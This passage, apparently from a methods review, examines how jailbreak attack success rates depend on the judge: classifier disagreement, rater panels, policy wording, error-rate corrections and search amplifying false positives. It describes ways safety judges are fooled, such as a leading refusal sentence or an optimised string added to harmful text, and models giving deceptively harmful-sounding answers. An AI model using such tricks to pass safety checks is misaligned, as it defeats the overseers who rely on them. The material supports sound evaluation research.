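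The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. Her written criterion mixed compliance and harm. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if the model agreed and offered steps towards the goal, even if those steps wouldn't work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news or insults, the content had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes didn't count.

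The table shows each judge's ASR for the GCG attack, how many human-labelled successes the judge missed, and how many extra successes it counted across both models.

| Judge | Llama 2 ASR | Llama 3 ASR | Missed | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
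| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest ASRs, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama 3 responses. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted ten. They split over the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 successes the annotator found. Although the judges agreed about the many obvious failures, they disagreed about most of the responses that determine the ASR.

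Raw agreement with human labels can make a poor judge look accurate. OpenAI Moderation matched the human label for 92% of responses, but a judge that labeled every attack unsuccessful would have matched it for 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation and 0.81 for the best judge, a GPT-4o prompt that states criteria and asks for a yes or no.

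The total can also be correct when individual verdicts are wrong. The GPT-4o judge with a 1–5 scale and the annotator each counted 48 successes, but only 32 responses were counted by both.

### Two judges, opposite rankings

The human labels show almost no difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and six of the eight judges put them within a percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, at 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look weaker, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama 2.

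The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 human-labelled successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. It missed only five of Llama 2's 22 successes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not labelled as successes, and 32 of them contained a refusal phrase. Most of these were replies to requests about bombs or weapons. The service receives only the response, and Wan and colleagues conclude that it flags refusals for mentioning bombs.

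This example is weaker evidence about definitions than it seems. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation gap remains statistically significant (p = 0.03), and flagging a refusal is an error under any of the three criteria. That p-value may also be too low because AdvBench contains many near-duplicate prompts.

Other results do reflect different definitions. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. Llama 3 answered one fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxic-language classifier, which can miss instructions for a crime if they are politely worded. They dropped it because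 it flagged only three responses, none of which the annotator counted as a successful attack.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may produce different kinds of borderline answers. One person assigned the labels, and another annotator could reasonably decide some cases differently. Llama Guard 3's prompt also omitted the list of hazards, which may have changed its verdicts. Even so, all eight judges found the attack that disables refusal far more successful than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

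### The scoring cutoff

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator must choose a cutoff. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $c$ is the cutoff, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \ge c\,],$$

which can only fall as $c$ rises. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same scores from the GPT-4o judge with a 1–5 scale. Counting every response that scored at least 3 gave an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only those with the maximum score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

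The ASR from the 0–10 judge stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cutoffs. The judge's scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, so few responses fell between cutoffs.

The choice of cutoff can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each give 100 responses. Model A has 30 that score 3 or 4 and five that score 5, while model B has ten that score 3 or 4 and 12 that score 5. With a cutoff of 3, the ASRs are 35% for A and 22% for B. With a cutoff of 5, they are 5% and 12%. Model A gives partial help more often and model B gives complete help more often, so the cutoff should depend on how dangerous partial help is.

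### Larger gaps between judges

Judges can differ by much more than they did on the GCG responses. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two classifiers scored the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Granite Guardian labeled 4.4% of them unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% unsafe, a ratio of about 15 to one.

Granite Guardian passed more than half of the responses that the HarmBench classifier flagged, so the HarmBench classifier was not just a stricter version of it. Both classifiers flagged the same 0.12% of all responses. Different definitions of harm don't fully explain the gap between their results, since a blind check by hand found real harm in 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged and 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged.

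The gap nearly disappears if one success per goal is enough. Biroli collected 30,000 responses to each of 400 base prompts. Granite Guardian flagged at least one success for all 400, and the HarmBench classifier did so for 398. An evaluator who reported only that result would conclude the choice of judge hardly mattered.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case from earlier work in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models under the same jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Because Haiku's ASR rose by 40 points while Sonnet's fell by four, no single adjustment for strictness could reconcile the two sets of results.

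### Human raters and the groups they belong to

Human judges also apply different standards, especially to hate speech and stereotypes. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, examined this using 8,360 conversations in which 225 testers tried to make a chatbot break a rule. When a conversation was about a particular group, such as Black women, raters from that group normally judged it. The researchers also had raters from outside the group judge some of these conversations.

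Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for other raters, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both groups, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the conversations.

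If the 10-point gap is real, the panel's make-up affects the score. A panel with 80% of its raters from the targeted group would give an average rate of $0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.48$, and a panel with 20% would give 0.42. A reader comparing two models rated by different panels could mistake those 6 points for a difference in safety.

Group membership mattered less for the attackers. Testers who belonged to the group they were asked to target made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other testers. When Weidinger and colleagues counted violations of any rule, the rates were 41% and 35%. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was significant. The study therefore gives more reason to control who judges hate speech than who elicits it, although it doesn't rule out a small effect of the tester's group.

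### When disagreement is error

Agreement among the STAR raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each rater also wrote an explanation, which makes it possible to see why they disagreed.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When a tester had tricked the chatbot into a harmful statement, some raters blamed the tester and recorded that the chatbot had not broken the rule. In a red-team evaluation the attacker is supposed to trick the model, so blame is irrelevant to the construct. Clearer instructions could remove this source of variation.

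Other disagreement comes from differences in knowledge. Raters from the targeted group more often marked a conversation as a violation when it only alluded to the group. An outsider who misses an allusion has made an error, even if both raters would define hate speech the same way. Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own labels. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Evaluators can test for such errors by supplying the missing information and asking the rater to judge again.

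Raters from the targeted group also marked "positive" stereotypes more often, but an outsider can fully understand such a statement and still think it harmless. Raters similarly disagreed about whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes promotes them, and whether a disclaimer makes a list of stereotypes acceptable. More information may not settle such cases, because the raters disagree about what the rule should forbid.

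In such cases there is no single ideal criterion $s$. Each group $g$ has its own standard, and so its own true success probability $\alpha_g$.

Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of each $\alpha_g$, or of their average in a particular mix, but doesn't settle which standard to use. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the affected group's judgement should take priority, because its members know the relevant stereotypes from experience and bear the harm. But groups are not unanimous, and the study's procedure allowed two raters from the same group to disagree. An evaluator who adopts the affected group's standard has chosen a definition of the construct and still needs a rule for combining the members' verdicts.

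The rule for combining raters' votes can matter more than the choice of raters. Suppose three raters judge 100 responses. All three flag 20 of them, exactly two flag another 10, and only one flags another 15. The ASR is 45% if one vote is enough, 30% by majority and 20% if the vote must be unanimous. In STAR, when two ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-step scale, a third rater read both explanations and gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings so that other analysts could apply a different rule.

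### Do judges follow the written policy?

Evaluators can give a language-model judge their own definition as a written policy. This works only if the judge changes its verdicts when the policy changes in substance and keeps them when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements on records of AI agents' actions in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They used four small models as judges and a larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a check.

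First they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but, for example, prohibited only "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". On 200 records, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge to 70.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The strictness of the policy can therefore move the measured failure rate by dozens of percentage points while the agents' behaviour stays the same.

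The judges' verdicts changed in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. Many of the records had human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues built their main sample so that the two labels differed for half of these records. If the 200 records had the same mix, human verdicts would have changed on about 50% of them. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts in response to the new policy and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few, although the human raters may have used somewhat different policies from the judges.

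To test the effect of wording, the researchers rearranged sentences, replaced words with equally strong ones, or moved exceptions to the front of the policy. Three annotators checked that each rewrite kept the meaning. A judge may give different verdicts even when it sees an identical prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted that baseline:

$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun}).$$

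Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, $\Delta$ was a non-significant 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and between 3.5% and 7.6% for the other three small judges. Moving the exceptions had an especially large effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 ($\Delta$ = 9.1%). For GPT-5.6 Sol the average was −0.8%, so the rewrites changed its verdicts no more than a rerun did.

Weng and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes of policy and to mere rewording with "comparable strength". Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the small judge most sensitive to rewording, the lenient policy changed 35% of verdicts, while the rewrites changed 7.6% more than a rerun did.

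They also report that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under a rewrite that kept the meaning. This share includes ordinary variation between runs, and it was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no effect of rewording. Half of the records in the main sample were clear cases, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so about 30% of changes would fall in this category by chance. The baseline-corrected figures are better evidence, and they show a real but modest effect of wording on some judges.

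A modest effect can distort a close comparison if the changes go mostly one way. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these verdicts would have changed on a rerun anyway. The remaining shift matters most in comparisons between studies that word their policies differently.

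A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second one.

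## Errors by the judge

From here on, the definition of success is fixed, so a verdict that departs from it is a mistake rather than a different view of what counts as harm. A judge will make such mistakes on some responses. If it marks a failed attack as successful, the error is a false positive and raises the attack success rate (ASR). If it marks a successful attack as failed, the error is a miss and lowers the ASR.

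### How the two errors enter the score

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge marks as successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly unsuccessful attacks that it marks as successful. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, $s$ the correct verdict and $J$ the judge's verdict, with 1 for a success. For one response per goal,

$$P(J=1) = P(J=1 \mid s=1)\,P(s=1) + P(J=1 \mid s=0)\,P(s=0).$$

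The left side is the ASR that the judge will report on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a language-model judge flagged as violations 104 of the 122 responses that people had labelled as violations and 15 of the 157 that people had labelled as harmless, giving a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.096. If those rates held everywhere, a model with a true violation rate of 5% would score 13% on average, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 78%. The two errors cancel only at a true rate of about 39%. Below that rate, the judge makes a model look less robust than it is, and above it, more robust.

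If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two models, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_A) - \mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}_B) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B).$$

The measured gap is smaller than the true gap, but the order stays correct as long as the judge's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. With the rates from ATTCK-R, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.6.

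### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

The order is no longer safe if the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. These rates fit their example:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
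| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

Model A looks 14 points more robust, although the two models are equally robust and the judge is equally accurate on both. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the ASR depends on their difference. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 80% accuracy, the expected ASR can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70.

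Error rates differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite a finding that attack success rates fall as responses get longer. Extra text at the end of a response rarely makes the earlier part harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rates change with length. If so, a model gets a better score for writing longer responses.

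A researcher can check whether the judge's errors differ between conditions by comparing its verdicts with human labels in each one. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, with extra responses sampled from near the judge's cutoff, and agreed with the judge on 80%. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have changed the four attack success rates by an estimated +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 points, without reversing any of the main orderings. But the gap between the first and third conditions would have changed by nearly 11 points, which might have erased or reversed a smaller difference between them.

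### Working back to the true rate

Solving the error formula for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For model A this is $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$, and for model B it is $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$. The correction recovers the true rate for both models, so the false difference disappears. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

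The correction needs each model's own error rates. Applying model A's rates to model B gives $(0.60 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73$, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026) reports a real case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where judges marked answers to exam questions. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, TPR minus FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models with one shared set of rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Sharing rates halves the labelling, but Fiedler points out that an evaluator needs labels for both models to check whether sharing is safe.

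The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by TPR − FPR. With 264 goals, an ASR of 0.46 has a margin of about 6 points either way. Dividing by a difference of 0.60 widens this to 10 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. If the judge is barely better than chance, with a difference of 0.10, the margin becomes 60 points, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

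The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), which deals with medical tests, notes that this happens when the observed rate is below the FPR. Suppose an evaluator measured an FPR of 0.16 on difficult responses and then tested a very robust model that scored 0.04. With a TPR of 0.76, the formula gives −0.20. Unless this is due to chance, the FPR from the difficult responses does not apply to this model, probably because most of its answers are plain refusals that no judge would flag.

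When a judge flags nothing, reweighting can't estimate the true success rate. At best, the evaluator can set an upper limit. If a judge with a TPR of 0.20 flags none of 100 responses, the data are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge monitoring AI agents handling transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch.

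### Correcting with precision alone

A simpler correction needs labels only for the responses that the judge flagged. From these the analyst works out the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes, and multiplies the ASR by it. Since precision equals $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$ divided by the expected ASR,

$$\mathrm{ASR} \times \text{precision} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha.$$

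Multiplying each model's score by the judge's precision removes the false positives but leaves the misses. Precision is 0.83 for model A and 0.75 for model B, so the corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.45. Both are too low, and two equal models still look different. Dividing each corrected score by the judge's true positive rate for that model would give 0.5, but estimating that rate requires people to label some unflagged responses.

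How much this matters depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained specifically to label harmful responses. The others were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to grade each response. The paper reports precision and recall (the TPR), and the ASRs below are derived from its published rates.

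| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45.3% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The four judges' attack success rates for the same responses ranged from 3% to 53%. The correction works well for the classifier, which misses very little harm, but it moves the prompted judges' scores further from the human figure because they err mainly by missing harm. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four but misses more than 80% of the successful attacks. Gao didn't tune the grading instruction, so better wording might have raised the prompted judges' recall.

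Precision from one dataset doesn't carry over to another with a different success rate. The classifier's counts imply an FPR of about 0.16. Suppose its TPR and FPR stay the same, but only 5% of attacks truly succeed. The expected ASR is then

$$0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.16 \times 0.95 \approx 0.20,$$

and precision falls to about 0.24, because there are far fewer successes to find and more failures to mistake for them. An evaluator who multiplied 0.20 by the published precision of 0.835 would report 17%, more than three times the true rate. This mistake is easy to make when testing a new defence, since the purpose of a defence is to change the success rate.

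TPR and FPR are less sensitive to the success rate, but they still depend on the kinds of response in the data. A judge will have a lower FPR on a set of blunt refusals than on a set of evasive half-answers. If a stronger model's non-compliant responses are mostly blunt refusals, the judge's FPR on that model will probably be lower.

### Harmful text in a polite frame

Gao then tested whether the judges' verdicts depended on a response's content or its style. He took responses that a judge had correctly flagged, left the harmful text unchanged and added harmless text around it, such as a refusal, pleasantries or an educational or fictional framing.

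A single refusal sentence at the start of a response changed the verdict from harmful to safe in 39% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen2.5-3B. At least one of the four framings changed the verdict in 57%, 83% and 100% of cases, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B had correctly flagged only 47 and 16 responses before the framings were added, so their percentages are rough. For the HarmBench classifier, the figure was 3.4%.

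Two annotators checked 80 of the responses whose verdicts had changed. After settling their five disagreements, they found that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators as well.

In a more determined attack, Gao used the classifier's internal calculations to search for a meaningless string to add to the response, and 21 of 30 confident verdicts changed. An ordinary model under test is very unlikely to produce such a string by accident. The weakness matters more when someone optimises an attack or a defence against the same classifier that will score it.

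Refusal sentences, by contrast, occur naturally, and some models apologise before complying. Suppose two models each give in to 40% of attacks, but one opens half of its harmful answers with an apology. Phi-3.5-mini's error rates as a judge imply an expected ASR of 33% for the plain model and 28% for the apologetic one, assuming an apology never helps the judge catch an answer it would have missed. A developer could get the same five-point improvement by training the model to apologise more, even if it still gave in to just as many attacks. Gao's prompted judges are small by current standards, and he tested no frontier model, so the size of the effect may differ with a stronger judge.

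### Near-chance accuracy on difficult cases

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report a much bleaker finding in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that judges do only slightly better than chance. They attacked four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using 100 HarmBench requests and five attack methods. People labelled 6,642 of the responses on a five-point scale, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four published judges.

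One comparison of accuracy between attacks and models used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attack was to repeat a plain request, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and as high as 58% on responses from the larger Gemma model. An attack that makes one model's responses hard to judge may therefore not do so for another, and a single validation figure can't describe the judge's accuracy for every combination of attack and model.

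Moving the judges' cutoffs would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

These results cover only responses that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful before any human saw them. The filter was reasonable because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. But it also removed nearly all the easy cases. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset because it flagged every response there, even though its accuracy on ordinary outputs could still be high.

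Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are plain refusals and 200 are the kind that StrongREJECT flags. A judge that is right about 99% of the refusals and 55% of the rest has an overall accuracy of $(792 + 110)/1000 = 90\%$. This judge would appear reliable in a validation study of all 1,000 responses, even though an audit of the 200 flagged ones would show it to be little better than guessing.

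This partly explains why other studies report higher figures than the audit. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of Gao's responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that it agreed with them on 88% of a set of 400 responses that included refusals.

That can't be the whole explanation, however, because Mu also used a set of 330 responses that left out refusals, and a version of StrongREJECT still reached 93% accuracy on it. Those responses all came from GPT-4o mini, and may be easier to judge than responses from the small open-weight models in the other study. Schwinn's team also selected responses that another judge had flagged, which picks out cases where judges tend to make the same mistake. Their labellers rated whether the model tried to comply, while some judges also look for useful detail, so part of the disagreement may come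 from different criteria.

On Mu's second set, a judge with high accuracy again produced many false positives. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%. Its published rates imply that 30 of the 85 responses it flagged were false positives, and that the set contained 73 real successes.

In the Schwinn audit, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmful, so its precision on these attacks was very low, at 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts and its description of the scores are consistent with 22%.) The audit has no labels for unflagged responses, so we can't tell from it how many successes StrongREJECT missed or what the true ASR was.

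Schwinn and colleagues suggest using requests that are easier to judge. Keeping the 41 requests with the most accurate verdicts raised average accuracy to 70%. They report the starting accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. They chose the requests using the same data that produced the 70%, so that figure is probably optimistic. Dropping the difficult requests also narrows the test. If propaganda is harder to judge than violence, the reduced set will test propaganda less.

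### Misses in tests of current models

Misses get less attention than false positives, but they can matter more in tests of current systems. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI in which a response counts as a success only if it passes three automatic checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Requiring all three makes false positives rare but increases misses. On 600 attempts against models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, the automatic verdict agreed with the human label 89% of the time. The false positive rate was only 2.3%, but the checks missed 23.6% of the real successes.

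The judge's miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. The team calls an attack universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one topic. If the judge missed a third of successes for every biology attack, even one that worked on all the requests would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal in that topic. The team did find ten universal biology attacks on Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss fewer successes for some attacks than for others. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence that none exist than finding none for cyberattacks.

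The miss rate also depends on how the team chose the 600 attempts. For Gemini and Grok, half the sample came from responses the judge had flagged. Suppose 95 of 100 flagged responses and 20 of 100 unflagged ones are real successes. In a half-and-half sample, the judge misses 20 of 115 successes, or 17%. If the full data contain nine unflagged responses for every flagged one, the judge misses 180 of every 275 successes, or 65%. An analyst who samples by verdict therefore has to reweight the results to match the full data before using the TPR or FPR in a correction.

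The team labelled 100 randomly chosen attempts each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Attacks on these models rarely succeeded, so the sample can show that false positives are rare, but it contains too few successful attacks for a good estimate of how often the judge misses one.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce these errors, but it adds little when each judge is barely better than chance, which is when help is most needed. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time.

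Judges also tend to err on the same responses. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the scores of their four judges and found no clear relationship with the human ratings. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong. The researchers then measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the four judges, whose overall accuracies were 51% to 59%, were right about only 17% to 30% of these responses. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

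Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies responses that a person should check. These results come from responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so a panel may help more on a set that includes easier responses.

### How search collects mistakes

A larger attempt budget gives an imperfect judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that every response to a goal is harmless and that the judge wrongly flags each one independently with probability FPR. The probability of at least one flag in $K$ responses is

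$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FPR})^K.$$

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the probability that it flags at least one of 100 harmless responses is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. An evaluator who counts any flag as a success would report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 63% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. With an FPR of 0.1% and 10,000 attempts, the ASR would be almost 100%.

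Real evaluations mix goals that the attack can achieve with goals that it can't. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01. With one attempt per goal, the true ASR is 1% and the expected score is 1.9%. With 100 attempts per goal, the true ASR is about 20% but the expected score is about 71%, so a judge that seemed adequate for single attempts is too inaccurate for the larger budget.

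The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge instead misreads every response to a few goals and none to the others, extra attempts don't add false positives on new goals. Most judges probably fall between these two cases, and an evaluator can estimate where a judge falls by checking whether false positives keep appearing on new goals as the number of attempts grows.

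Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search. In ATTCK-R, the attacker uses a judge's feedback after each turn to plan the next one. Such a search moves towards responses the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Attacks that make many attempts also benefit from the judge's mistakes, even if no one intends it.

Schwinn and colleagues found the largest correction for Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request and tries again. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack.

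That fall depends on the form of the correction. Multiplying by precision treats each goal as if it had a single flagged response. If a goal has $k$ flagged responses and each is real with independent probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one is real is

$$1 - (1-\pi)^k.$$

If the judge's precision is 20%, one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real success, while ten have an 89% chance of including at least one. Best-of-N can collect many flagged responses per goal, so its corrected attack success rate (ASR) could be much higher than its reported ASR multiplied by the judge's precision. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

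*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this version of the correction and warns that precision may differ between goals and that errors may be correlated. In the extreme case, the judge is right about every flagged response for 20% of the goals and wrong about every one for the rest. The chance that at least one flag for a goal is correct is then 20%, whether there is one flag or ten. Average precision alone can't show where the true chance falls between 20% and 89%, so people have to check the flagged responses goal by goal.

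The audit also tested whether responses became more harmful as an attack progressed, and human ratings stayed roughly flat. This fits with attacks getting better at raising the judge's score without making responses more harmful, but the researchers note that the filter could also explain the result. People saw only flagged responses, so their ratings leave out any progress from refusals to compliance.

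### Empty and invented answers

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) criticised the results of counting any non-refusal as a success. As Gao recounts, the paper showed that many attacks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but its answer had little real content. An attack that confuses a model can easily produce such answers, since a confused model may neither refuse nor help.

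Their remedy, the StrongREJECT judge, gives a refusal a score of zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. In Mu's comparison, this rubric did better than judges that give a single overall verdict. JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. The same researchers created JADES and one of the datasets, but JADES also came first on the other dataset, which came from a different team.

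A judge with a rubric can still pass empty answers. All 6,642 responses in the Schwinn audit had passed a version of StrongREJECT, but people rejected most of them. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that passed responses consisting only of a marker for unknown text or for the end of the text. The researchers who used that judge noticed the mistake and filtered those responses out.

Invented answers are harder to detect because they can be detailed and fluent. Made-up instructions that wouldn't work count as a failed attack if the criterion requires real harm, but a judge has to know the subject to recognize that they wouldn't work. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on correct harmful knowledge. They also cite one in which models deliberately gave deceptive answers that sounded harmful.

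Suppose two models each give a detailed answer to 30% of harmful requests, and 90% of one model's answers are correct but only 30% of the other's. A judge that can't check facts gives both an ASR of 30%, although the true rates are 27% and 9%. If a developer trains a model to give attackers false instructions, the ASR measured by such a judge won't fall, and it will rise if the model used to refuse.

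A judge can exclude answers with no substance by comparing each response with a list of expected facts. Timm and colleagues built such lists from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers and required a response to contain at least half of the harmful elements. But the DeepSeek model may have invented some details, in which case the judge would reward another model for repeating them and penalise a correct answer. The human labellers can't fully correct for this, because they were not subject experts and checked whether an answer was specific and consistent, not whether it was true.

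### When a defence changes the judge's accuracy

A defence can change how responses look as well as how often they are harmful, and the judge's false positive and false negative rates may change as a result. If so, the scores before and after the defence are subject to different error rates.

If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, a model with a true ASR of 40% has an expected score of about 37%. A defence that makes the model add disclaimers without preventing any harmful answers could lower the judge's TPR to 0.60. The score would fall to about 25%, and the defence would appear to stop a third of the attacks. A different defence could halve the true ASR to 20% but make the model produce garbled text, which raises the FPR to 0.15. With the TPR still at 0.90, the score would fall only to 30%, so this defence would look less effective than the first even though it stops half of the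 attacks.

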